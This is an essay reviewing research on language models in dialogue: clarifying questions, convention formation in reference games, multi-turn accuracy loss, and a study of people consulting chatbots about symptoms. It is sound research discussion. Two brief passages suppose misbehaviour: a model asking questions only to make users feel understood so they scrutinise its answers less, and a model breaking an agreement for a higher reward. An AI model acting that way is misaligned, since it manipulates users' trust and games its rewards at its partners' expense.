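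The scoring is a little harsh, because the model in this test is an overhearer. It can't ask the man what he likes, and the person asking the question may not know either. Saying that the recording doesn't give the answer is a perfectly good reply, and it is strange to give it only half as much credit as a request for clarification.

### Learning from other people's questions

*It Couldn't Help But Overhear* argues that a model is also an overhearer while it learns. Suppose Bob asks Alice what she is looking at, and she says that magpies are building a nest outside. Bob could reply "Awesome!", but he asks "Building what?" A model trained on the transcript will learn that "Building what?" can follow a remark about magpies. The transcript doesn't record whether Bob misheard, was distracted, or didn't know the word "nest", so the model can't learn from it why he asked.

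*It Couldn't Help But Overhear* tested how well people do at the same task. In a drawing game, one player describes a scene and the other reconstructs it from clip art. Three people decided whether they would ask for clarification at 90 moments in other players' games. The original players had asked at half of these moments. One of the three would have asked at 36 per cent of them and another at 85 per cent. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, agreement among the three averaged 0.18, and it fell to 0.06 when the original players' decisions were included.

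This pilot was small, but it supports the claim that people's questions can't be predicted well from a transcript. It is less clear why a model should need to predict them. Bob asked because he had missed something, whereas a useful assistant should ask because it is missing something itself, and it may be able to learn to do this without knowing what Bob was thinking. The argument shows that copying other people's questions is a poor way to learn when to ask, but it leaves open whether a model trained on transcripts could learn this in some other way.

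### Inability or habit

Someone who never asks for directions may be unable to tell that he is lost, or he may hate asking. Similarly, a model that answers an ambiguous question without requesting clarification may not have detected the ambiguity, or it may be able to list the possible meanings when prompted but have learned to answer immediately.

Some evidence suggests that training encourages the habit. When the 2023 team trained an open model on pairs of answers, with one marked as better, the timing of its questions and acknowledgements became less and less like people's. In those pairs, 18 per cent of the rejected answers contained a question, compared with 14 per cent of the preferred ones. This difference would make a model slightly less likely to ask questions. But clarifying questions made up less than 1 per cent of the model's turns both before and after this training, so the training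 can't be the only reason they were rare.

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested whether ten language models ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous, and whether they can recognise the ambiguity. They used 1,000 questions, including 575 ambiguous ones such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film. When the models simply had to answer, they almost always did, and no model asked for clarification in more than about 5 per cent of its replies to ambiguous questions. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most of the models correctly identified 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones.

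Su and Cardie conclude that models often know that a question is ambiguous and don't show it. The gap is real, but "know" is too strong, because many of the models also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous. A model that called every question ambiguous would have spotted all the ambiguous ones. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were also already old at the time of the study.

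A better test would start from what a particular model knows. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) uses the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has learned about only one of the films has no reason to ask which one is meant. To find out which answers a model knows, the researchers have it list the plausible ones, write a more specific question for each, and then answer those questions. They count an answer as known if the model reliably gives it again.

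Researchers could use this method to find questions for which a model knows two answers, and then see whether it asks which one the user wants. If it doesn't ask, the reason can't be that it doesn't know the alternatives. They could then tell it to ask whenever it needs to. If it starts asking about the ambiguous questions and still answers the clear ones, it probably already had the ability to tell when to ask, but not the habit of asking. If it starts asking about everything, it can't tell when a question is needed.

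GPT-3.5 came close to failing the second part of such a test. When the researchers told it to ask clarifying and follow-up questions where appropriate, its follow-up questions in the emotional support conversations rose from 11 to 42 per cent of turns, well above the human rate of 28. It asked few clarifying questions, and their timing matched people's choices no better than chance. The 2025 team had more success with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used a second program to predict when the user would run into trouble, and told the model to ask only then. Its score on their test, which rewards asking at the right times, rose to 54 per cent, while the unaided models averaged 23. But the second program decided when to ask, and the researchers had used similar predictions to write the test. The result therefore shows that the model could ask a question when told to, which is easier than recognising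 when to ask.

More recent models are much better at asking when someone tells them to. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 real software jobs, each of which had paid a freelancer at least $4,000. A model questioned a simulated client whose request left out important details. One copy of the model then wrote the software, and another answered questions about what the client wanted, with no further help. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5 per cent on these questions and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.3. Their software passed all its tests in 67 and 60 per cent of the jobs, respectively. The models could also learn some of the requirements from files, and the client was unusually patient and precise, so the scores weren't due only to the models' skill at asking. Still, a model probably couldn't do this well if it had no idea what it was missing.

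Li and colleagues test understanding after the conversation, by asking what the model learned from it. This suits an individualist, because if understanding existed only while the model and the client were talking, the second copy would have none to show.

The instructions told these models to ask, so the results don't show whether they would have asked without being told to. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, left that choice to the model. They gave five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, 48 practical computer tasks in which the goal, the background information or the rules were unclear or missing. Each model worked in four harnesses, the software that passes instructions to a model and carries out its actions. How often the models asked for clarification varied more between harnesses than between models, so a low rate of asking isn't simply a measure of a model's ability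 to understand.

They also found that when the rules were unclear or missing, the models finished almost as many tasks as before, but the share of attempts that obeyed the rules fell by 73 percentage points. The researchers estimated that answering the models' questions would have prevented few of these violations. As in the Jungle Book problem, a model with no sign that a file is off limits has no reason to ask before opening it.

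Older models rarely asked for clarification, apparently partly out of habit and partly because they couldn't tell when a question was needed. For the best models of late 2026, habit and the surrounding software seem to be the main reasons. Counting questions is a poor test of understanding in any case. *Is That Clear?* (2026) warns that people who have answered a model's question may feel better understood and so check its answer less carefully, even if the answer is wrong. A model could learn to ask questions just to give that impression, even when it doesn't need the answers.

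### Pairs of models that talk and still fail

Even models that exchange all the relevant information may fail to act on it. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of models share a supply of materials such as wood and stone. Each model had its own projects, which needed different materials and earned different rewards, and couldn't see the other model's projects. Each could send up to five messages before they both placed their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any material, both got nothing. The researchers used only problems that each model could solve alone when it had all the information.

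Pairs of models did much better when they could talk. When their goals conflicted most, they reached the best joint result in 33 per cent of rounds, compared with 7.5 per cent when they couldn't talk. When their goals were fully compatible, talking raised the figure from 40 to 70 per cent. But they still often failed at problems that either model could have solved alone. In some pairs, the models settled for an equal split without finding out what each other needed. In others, one model proposed to take six units of stone and its partner agreed, but the first model then made a new plan and ordered a different amount.

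Asking more questions would not have fixed all of this. In another experiment, the researchers showed one pairing of models both sets of projects from the start. The models over-ordered less often, but they broke agreements about as often as before. They reached the best result in 50 per cent of rounds, about the same as the 53 per cent without the extra information.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in the interaction rather than in either model's reasoning. This is the reverse of perceptual crossing, because the pair failed at something each model could do alone. But a model working alone sees everything at once and has made no agreements, so the solo test doesn't show whether it can keep to an agreement from several messages earlier while it plans its order. A single model could lack that ability. A model may also have understood the agreement and broken it for a higher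 reward. The study included no human pairs and none of the companies' flagship models, so we don't know how much better either would have done.

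## Language models in reference games

People who play several rounds of a reference game with the same partner usually make fewer mistakes and use fewer words as they play. Researchers have tested whether vision-language models do the same.

Studies of language models in reference games usually measure accuracy, effort (the number of words or turns) and word reuse, which is the share of words in a description that also appeared in the previous description of the same picture. Suppose a director first describes a picture of a basket as "the one that looks like a scary rodent with red eyes" and in the next round says "scary rodent". Word reuse is 100 per cent because both words appeared in the first description, but it would also be 100 per cent if the director repeated the whole description. Word reuse therefore suggests a conceptual pact only when the descriptions also get shorter.

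### Models as overhearers

In the simplest test, the model is an overhearer. Wang and colleagues used recordings from 2001 in which ten pairs of students matched pictures of ten dogs and ten baskets, in four rounds each. Nobody had published the recordings, so the models could not have learned from them. Every pair matched all the pictures correctly in every round. The researchers gave seven models the transcripts and, for each round, the ten pictures plus three extra ones in a new arrangement. They then asked the models for the order of the director's pictures.

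Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best average score in any round, 76.5 per cent on the baskets in round two. None of the downloadable models scored above 43 per cent. Reading more of a pair's conversations did not reliably help. GPT-4o and Gemini gained two or three points a round on average when they started from the beginning, but not steadily, and some of the smaller models got worse. Human overhearers in the original tangram experiment had improved over the rounds, but this study had no human overhearers for the conversations about dogs and baskets, so we don't know how far behind people the models were.

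Much of the models' difficulty seems to have been keeping their place in a long transcript. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the first conversation about the dogs one description at a time, its accuracy rose by 16 points. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 VL 32B, gained 13 points on the dogs and 17 on the baskets. The models improved even though they still couldn't take part, so being an overhearer may not have been their main problem. When GPT-4o got all four transcripts about the baskets at once, its accuracy in the last round fell by 26 points.

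In other conditions, earlier conversation helps a great deal. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) gave four downloadable models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 VL, written descriptions of twelve tangrams from ten human games. Without any earlier conversation, the models did only slightly better than guessing. After reading earlier rounds of the same game, they gave the right figure a probability of about 80 per cent. Earlier rounds of other people's games raised it only to between 30 and 50 per cent, so the models were picking up the names that particular players used, not only getting used to the task.

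These results conflict less than they seem to. In the tangram study, the models received the correct answer after every description, and each figure kept the same letter throughout. If "stair climber" was figure C in round two, a model could answer C in round three without using the images. Wang and colleagues rearranged the pictures each round, which blocks this shortcut. In separate experiments, they gave the models the correct answers or kept the pictures in place. Neither change helped much, but the shortcut requires both. Tan and colleagues found that accuracy was low when they left out earlier descriptions of the same figure, as we would expect if the models were reusing earlier answers.

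The tangram study therefore shows that a model can learn a group's private names for figures by reading. It is weaker evidence that the model can work out why a figure got its name.

### Newer models that can ask questions

In *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, Wang and Rambow (2026) tested eight newer models on the same dogs and baskets, a second set of baskets, and tangrams. GPT-5.4 played the director, using descriptions people had given in successful games. There were four conditions. In the first, the model being tested received a full description and had to choose. In the second, it could also ask questions. In the third, it started with one vague detail. In the fourth, it started with nothing and had to ask yes-or-no questions.

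Even in their best conditions, most of the models were far less accurate than people. GPT-5.5 was 25 points behind overall and 40 on tangrams. Gemini 3.1 Pro was only 7 points behind overall, and it equalled people on one set of baskets. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers kept only games in which the human pair had done well (at least 90 per cent accuracy for tangrams).

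Questions could help when a model already had a description to check or correct. Accuracy was lowest when the models started without a description, even though they asked the most questions then. In principle, five well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one picture among 32, more than any of the sets contained. But good questions about tangrams are hard to find because two players may disagree about whether a figure looks like a dancer. No human pair played under these rules, so we don't know how well people would have done.

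Being able to ask questions is a contextual factor for these models, as it is for people. It can improve accuracy, but the models often choose correctly without it. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the newest models in any of these reference-game studies, and OpenAI and Google had both released better ones by December 2026.

### People and models as partners

In a real reference game, the director also has to adapt. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had 89 pairs match twelve baskets in four rounds, with the same director throughout. Thirty-two pairs were two people, and 18 were two copies of GPT-5.2. In the other 39, a person played with GPT-5.2. The person was the director in 22 of these and the matcher in 17. Players typed their messages and could send as many as they liked.

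The human pairs became more accurate and used about 75 fewer words each round. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket by the third round. Another director called a basket "the one we worked hard on last time".

The pairs of models started out more accurate than people and then got worse. They used about three times as many words as people in the first round and did not use fewer in later rounds. Word reuse was high, at 60 per cent or more, because the directors kept giving the same long descriptions. Matchers typically repeated a description in full when they placed a basket, where a person would have typed "got it".

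Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with GPT-5 and tangrams in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*. Their players took turns as director and went through ten figures five times. The director sent one message about each figure, and the matcher chose without replying. Both then saw whether the choice was right.

| Pair | Accuracy with baskets, first to last round | Accuracy with tangrams, first to last round | Words per tangram description |
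|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 80% to over 90% | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 |
| Two copies of a model | 92% to 77% | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 |
| A person and a model | Model directing: 85%, then about 15 points lower each round. Person directing: lowest at first, with no gain | 54% to about 70% | About 30 by the end |

With tangrams, the pairs of models overtook the people and became almost perfectly accurate, though they hardly shortened their descriptions. Pairs of earlier models had not improved this much. In a 2025 study summarised by Bingham (2026) in *TRACE*, Zhao and Conwell found that human pairs improved from 78 to 96 per cent accuracy, while pairs of the five models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, made no comparable progress.

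Pairs of a person and a model did badly in both studies. In the basket study, some human matchers tried asking GPT-5.2 questions and then gave up. In the tangram study, people and GPT-5 tended to describe the figures differently. In 68 per cent of their descriptions, human pairs mostly compared the figure to something, such as an ice skater. Pairs of models relied on comparison alone in 5 per cent of theirs. They usually listed triangles and squares, sometimes adding a comparison.

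Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use short comparisons and to shorten them as the game went on. Its messages became about as short as people's, and 59 per cent of its partners thought it was human. The mixed pairs became slightly more accurate, but were still much less accurate than the human pairs. So the length of GPT-5's messages was not the main reason the mixed pairs did worse.

Jones and colleagues suggest that the ability to form conventions belongs to a pair rather than an individual. Their evidence is that GPT-5 succeeds with GPT-5 and people succeed with people, so neither lacks the ability to coordinate with a partner. This sounds like interactionism, but an individualist can explain the same results by how well the partners match. A person sees a dancer where GPT-5 produces a list of shapes, and each has trouble using the other's descriptions. Similarly, two radios can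 communicate only if they are on the same frequency, but each radio has its frequency independently of the other. To support the claim that interaction is part of understanding, an interactionist would have to show that a pair develops an understanding of the figures that neither partner has individually, even after the game.

### What the models could remember

Members of both teams then ran a joint experiment to find out why pairs of models had behaved so differently (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026, *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*). They ran 40 five-round sessions, all with baskets, in which both players were copies of the same model, either GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. In half the sessions, the prompt gave the general principle from the January basket study, to be concise but informative. In the other half, the director was instructed to be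 as brief as possible and to use only one or two words in later rounds.

| Model | Instruction | Average words per round | Words per basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | General principle | 1,251 | 104 |
| GPT-5.2 | Order to be brief | 465 | 39 |
| GPT-5.5 | General principle | 710 | 59 |
| GPT-5.5 | Order to be brief | 173 | 14 |

These totals include everything both players wrote. When GPT-5.5 was ordered to be brief, its descriptions of all twelve baskets took 59 words in the first round and 33 in the last, which is fewer than three per basket. Typical descriptions were "tall cylinder" and "bunny red eye". By the last round, every word came from the previous round's description, and accuracy was still 97.5 per cent. GPT-5.2 also shortened its descriptions, but its accuracy in the last round was 92.5 per cent, perhaps because some had become too vague. When given the general principle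 instead, both models remained wordy.

Zeng, Paige and colleagues conclude that the instructions explain why one earlier study had found short, stable descriptions and the other had not. But the instructions don't explain the difference in accuracy. In January, the accuracy of GPT-5.2 pairs given the general principle had fallen to 77 per cent by the fourth round. In the new experiment, accuracy was high under both instructions.

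Much of the earlier decline may have happened because the models had no memory of the pictures from previous rounds. In January, the models could reread everything they had written, but the researchers removed each round's pictures when the round ended, because a human player could no longer see them either, though a human could remember them. A model that found "scary rodent" in an old transcript had to work out again which basket the players had meant. The joint experiment kept the earlier pictures in view, with right choices marked in green and wrong ones in red.

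We can't say how much of the decline this explains, because nobody has compared GPT-5.2 with and without the earlier pictures while keeping everything else the same. The new prompts also warned directors that the baskets were in a different order each round. In January, directors had sometimes described them in the wrong order, which caused some of the mistakes. The researchers had also corrected their software.

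A few extra runs from January suggest that memory was not the only problem. The main experiment used GPT-5.2 with step-by-step reasoning switched off. With reasoning switched on, pairs scored between 92 and 100 per cent in the last round, even though they still couldn't see the earlier pictures. This evidence is weak, because each setting had only one or two runs and a single basket changes a score by 8 percentage points.

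The January study is therefore weak evidence that models can't build common ground. A person who forgot what the baskets looked like after every round would also have trouble using a pact. Remembering what a name referred to is an enabling condition for relying on it later, and the experimenters had partly removed that condition. The same memory gap may have hurt the mixed pairs, but the joint experiment included only pairs of models, so it didn't test this.

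### Brevity by instruction and by training

People shorten their descriptions without being told to, probably because talking and typing take effort. A model doesn't get tired or bored, so its descriptions may be long only because it has no reason to be brief. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua et al., 2025), where people repeatedly described pictures to each other, some speakers also kept writing long descriptions in new words. This doesn't show that they failed to understand their partners.

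The researchers trained a model to be brief. They had one copy of Gemma 3 12B (the speaker), a fairly small model, describe one of four pictures to another copy (the listener). The speaker wrote four descriptions each time, and the listener guessed the picture from each. They then trained the speaker to favour the shortest description that had worked over longer ones and any that had failed. For example, if "man with a red kite on the beach" and "man with kite" both worked but "man" did not, the speaker would be trained to favour "man with kite" over the other two.

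When the trained model then played with human listeners, its descriptions of photographs became 41 per cent shorter over a game, while the listeners' success rose by 16 per cent. Its descriptions of tangrams became 29 per cent shorter, and success rose by 27 per cent. Listeners also responded faster to this model than to models not trained for brevity. A model trained only for success was more accurate but remained wordy. When a model was trained only for brevity, a simulated listener's accuracy was close to chance.

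In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) instead trained models on natural examples of people shortening their descriptions. The models improved but still did not match people. The researchers point out that people form conventions to save effort and communicate better, whereas the models learned to reproduce a pattern in the examples.

A conceptual pact depends on the partner having accepted the name, so short, stable descriptions are not enough. A director told to use two words in later rounds might do so without considering the matcher, although the prompt in the joint experiment allowed longer descriptions if the matcher kept getting a basket wrong. Vaduguru and colleagues' training comes closer to producing a pact, since it penalizes the speaker for a short description that fails. But the model may simply have learned to drop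 words from its last description. If so, it would shorten its descriptions just as much after a wrong guess as after a right one.

Researchers can check whether a director adapts to its partner's understanding by comparing what it says after successes and failures. Jones and colleagues found that when GPT-5 directed a person under its original prompt, it was no more likely to keep its wording after a success than after a failure. Human directors kept more of their wording after a success, and so did GPT-5 when its partner was another copy of GPT-5. Descriptions also changed less after a success in games with the prompt for short comparisons. This is some evidence that a prompted model can choose its words partly according to whether its partner understood them.

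A pact that results from a prompt or from training can still be real, just as an employee whose manager tells her to keep her messages short can still form real pacts with her colleagues. The pact is real if the name depends on the partner's acceptance, even if the speaker was originally trying to follow an order or earn a reward rather than save effort. Existing experiments show that models can produce short, stable names, but they have hardly tested whether those names depend on a particular partner.

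### What a change of partner would reveal

The best way to test this is to change the partner. People sensibly go back to longer descriptions with someone new. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) cites evidence that a name agreed with one partner can slow down or confuse another.

*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) approximates a change of partner by rearranging transcripts. Suppose Ana plays with Ben, and Clara plays with Dan. The researchers would take a round from each game, with the same figure and at about the same stage, and compare Ana's words with Clara's as if they had been partners. Both women have described the figure before, but not to each other. If real partners share more wording than these made-up pairs do, the difference probably comes from their history together.

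Among people, about one in five turns in real conversations contained wording that the partners shared, and the odds of this were nearly seven times as high in real pairs as in made-up ones. For GPT-5, shared wording averaged 97.9 per cent in real pairs and 98.2 per cent in made-up ones. The models shared most of their wording because they were copies of one model describing the same figures, not because they had agreed on it.

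This is a good reason not to treat shared wording as evidence of a pact, but it is less convincing as evidence that GPT-5 can't form one. The models' messages were about eight times as long as people's, so nearly all of them would contain some shared wording, which left the measure almost unable to detect an effect of history. The models also had fewer chances to agree on names. Their games ended as soon as a director revealed the target's label, so they described each figure less than twice on average, compared with about four times for people. The researchers reply that people already shorten their descriptions at the second mention, while the models barely did. The shared-wording measure would work better on GPT-5.5's descriptions, which are only two or three words long.

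Two copies of the same model also have less to agree on than two people do. Zeng, Li and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. These pairs did worse than pairs of copies, finishing between 8 and 63 per cent. The figures are rough, because the researchers ran each combination only once or twice and did not keep the earlier pictures in view. They still suggest that pairs of copies can succeed partly because the partners are so alike, and that testing a model only with its own copy may overstate how well it adapts.

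A more direct test would be to let a pair play five rounds and then, after telling the director, replace the matcher with a copy that has no record of the game. If the director still wrote "bunny red eye", it would probably be following a rule about later rounds. If it went back to a fuller description, and returned to the short name when the old partner came back, that would be good evidence of a pact, because its choice of words would depend on what each partner had learned.

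The researchers could also change the matcher without telling the director. If the new matcher understood the short names as well as the old one had, the names would not depend on a shared history. Anyone who can see the baskets might understand "tall cylinder", but only the old partner would understand "the one we worked hard on last time".

They could then give the newcomer the whole record of the earlier game, including the pictures and the choices. People who read other people's games in order still did much worse than the original matchers. But a model whose only memory is the text and pictures in its prompt has almost the same information whether it took part in a game or read the record afterwards, so the newcomer should do about as well as the partner it replaced. If it did, the original players' exchange would have enabled the newcomer's understanding by producing the names, but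 taking part in that exchange would not be part of the newcomer's understanding.

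## Scores on test questions and results in conversation

In a reference game, a model has to both interpret descriptions and deal with a partner, so a low score might reflect trouble with either. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) separated the two by giving models the same tasks with and without a conversation.

### One instruction in several messages

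The researchers took about 600 instructions from static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a model answers without any exchange. The tasks were writing Python functions, database queries and commands for other software, solving school maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising documents. The researchers split each instruction into pieces. The first piece usually gave the general aim, and the others added details. On most tasks, a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, played a user who revealed no more than one piece per message. It chose whichever piece best fitted the conversation, so it could reply with the relevant piece if the model being tested asked a question.

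One of the maths problems asks for the total calories in Andrew's pastries. He made 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins. A normal roll has 600 calories, a normal muffin has 450, and a mini version of either has a third as many. So the mini rolls have 200 × 200 = 40,000 calories, the mini muffins have 300 × 150 = 45,000, and the total is 85,000.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, first received only the request for the total. It made up four types of pastry, including a chocolate croissant, and estimated their calories. When the user mentioned the rolls and then the muffins, it added them to its list as the fifth and sixth types. Near the end, the user said how many calories a normal roll has, and the model correctly calculated 40,000 for the rolls. The last message gave the figure for a normal muffin. The model correctly calculated 45,000 for the muffins but never added the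 two results.

Cutting up an instruction also rewords it, and the rewording alone might lower a score. The researchers therefore included a control condition in which the model received all the pieces at once, as a list in a single message. They tested 15 models, with ten attempts at each instruction in each condition. These are the results for GPT-4.1, one of the best models in the study:

| Task | Original instruction | All the pieces in one message | One piece per message |
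|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Software commands | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all the models and tasks, scores averaged 95 per cent of those with the original instruction when the pieces came in one message, and 61 per cent when each piece came in a separate message. At 61 per cent, a score of 90 would fall to about 55.

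Laban and colleagues had already discarded instructions that models handled much worse as a list, so the high control scores are unsurprising. But discarding them was a sensible way to find instructions that rewording doesn't harm. The scoring also favoured the conversations, because a model could try an answer after every message and only its best one counted.

Splitting a task across several messages doesn't always lower a model's score. GPT-4o translated a German document no worse when it received two sentences at a time than when it had the whole document. Earlier translations remain usable when new sentences arrive, whereas a new condition in a programming task can change the whole program.

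### Less able or less reliable

A model's average score can fall because its best performance falls or because it becomes less reliable. Suppose a model tries ten problems ten times each. Given the full instructions, it always solves nine and never solves the tenth, so its average is 90 per cent. In conversation, its average falls to 60 per cent. If its best performance has fallen, it might now always solve six problems and never solve the other four. If it has become less reliable, it might still be able to solve the same nine, but each only six or seven times in ten.

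Laban and colleagues took a model's 90th-percentile score on each instruction as its best performance, and the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores as its unreliability. Best performance fell by about 16 per cent on average, while unreliability more than doubled. They concluded that the models had mainly become less reliable rather than less able.

The measure of best performance overstates how much of their ability models keep in conversation. On tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, a model that solves a problem in three conversations out of ten gets full marks, even though it fails in the other seven. Still, the result shows that models could often solve a problem in at least some conversations.

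Models seem to struggle partly because they answer too early and then build on their own guesses, as Llama did with the croissant. On the Python and maths tasks, scores averaged 31 when a model made its first attempt in the first fifth of the conversation and 64 when it waited until the last fifth. The problems themselves may explain some of this difference, since a model may be more likely to wait when it is obvious that something is missing. GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose by only one point when it was told that the user might leave things out and that it could ask for clarification.

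A final message that repeated all the pieces helped more. It raised GPT-4o's average on those tasks from 59 to 77, still well below the 91 it scored when the pieces came in a single message at the start. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the earlier conversation must have lowered its score.

### Whether newer models still get lost

The gap was smaller in newer models, but it had not closed. Laban's team repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average fall was 33 per cent, compared with 39 per cent in the original experiment, and some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks.

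Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, found a larger fall. On the four tasks with right and wrong answers, GPT-5.2 averaged about 91 per cent when it received the full instructions at once and 48.5 per cent when it received them one piece at a time. They put the pieces in a different order from Laban's team, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. In September, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The size of the loss depended on the model and the task, and models that scored higher with full instructions did not necessarily lose less in conversation.

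There are exceptions. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that could look up documents, and at least one kept nearly all of its accuracy when a question came in pieces. *ToolTurns* (2026) tested a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 74.7 per cent on opening requests and 68.6 per cent on second follow-ups. But the follow-ups were different requests, and the grading program wasn't given all the earlier evidence, so the drop isn't a clean measure of the effect of conversation. None of these retests includes the strongest models of December 2026.

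Liu and colleagues blame a mismatch between how users express themselves and how models interpret them, not a loss of ability in the models. They argue that neither larger models nor better training can fix this alone, because users leave out information the model needs. Their own experiment counts against that reason. They had a language model rewrite each conversation as one complete request, which raised GPT-5.2's average to 72.6 per cent. The rewriting model had learned some general rules from earlier failures but had no extra facts about the task, so much of what GPT-5.2 needed must already have been in the messages.

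Training can also help models follow instructions given in pieces. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to respond to such instructions as they already responded to complete ones, and the models then reached 92 to 100 per cent of their single-message performance. The training did not need a stronger model as a teacher, so the models apparently already had most of the ability and had to learn to use it in conversation.

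### People who asked a model about their symptoms

Laban's simulated users always revealed everything in the end, but real people may not. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine that they had a medical problem and decide what to do about it.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, the doctors agreed on the best of five courses of action, which ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.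 Everyone chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios and questions directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person using the model named one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
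| Model alone chose the best action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Person using the model chose it | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People using the models were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the control group. For example, if 33 in 100 people using a model had named one, about 46 in 100 in the control group would have.

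### Two places where information was lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario, but mentioned one in only 69% of cases when talking to a person. The person then named one in under 35% of cases. So information was lost on the way to the model, and more was lost on the way back.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out something important, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of these. A doctor would have asked about other symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter.

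The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. A model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave someone in Britain the Australian emergency number.

People had trouble telling the models' good suggestions from the bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were relevant. People listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39 per cent were relevant, only a little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

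The comparison with the models alone is somewhat unfair to the pairs. When tested alone, the models read descriptions written by doctors, who know what to mention. An answer also counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, which favours longer lists, and people gave short ones. The participants were not ill, so they had less reason to be careful. The researchers collected the data in 2024, with models that are now old. A current model might get more of the missing symptoms out of people, but it would take a new study with people to show this.

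None of these points explains why people with a model were worse at naming a condition than people without one, because the control group read the same scenarios and was no more ill than the group with a model.

### Simulated patients

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so Bean and colleagues checked whether a language model could stand in for them. They gave a model the scenario and the two questions, told it to act as the patient, and had it consult one of the three assistants. They ran 300 of these conversations.

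The simulated patients did much better than people. They named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time and chose the best action 57 per cent of the time. Their choices also varied much less than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, either all ten simulated patients chose the best action or none did.

The simulation gave little indication of which scenarios people find hard, information that could have made it useful even if its scores were always too high. When simulated patients scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another, people using GPT-4o scored only about 10 points higher at choosing an action, and that estimate is very uncertain. For naming conditions, there was no relationship.

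The study doesn't establish why the simulation failed, but several reasons are likely. A language model playing a patient has a good deal of medical knowledge, which helps it pick out the symptoms worth mentioning and the plausible suggestions. It writes clearly and processes long replies in full. It also resembles the assistant, and results from reference games between pairs of models show how much that can help. Copies of one patient model also have more uniform knowledge than people, who differ in what they know and what they leave out.

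Laban's simulated users have some of the same faults. Laban and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Chang and colleagues in which people passed on instructions through a chat and gave the whole instruction only 34 per cent of the time. Partly for this reason, Laban's team believe they have underestimated how badly models do with real users. They may be right, but their simulated users also rarely told the model it had gone wrong. A real user might have asked Llama why it was talking about croissants. We can't say which difference matters more without repeating the experiment with people.

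### Whose failure it was

An individualist can say that the models in the medical study understood the scenarios, and that people described the scenarios badly or didn't take in the models' answers. Each of these is a failure by one party. The table supports this reading, since the models did well when they worked alone from the full descriptions.

The same reading fits Laban's experiment less well. The user supplied everything the model needed and the model still failed, so neither the user nor the chat window explains the failure. The individualist should say instead that the model was poor at revising its interpretation as new information arrived. Revising an interpretation is still an ability of one party. The training by Chen and colleagues is good evidence for this view, because it nearly closed the gap by changing only the model.

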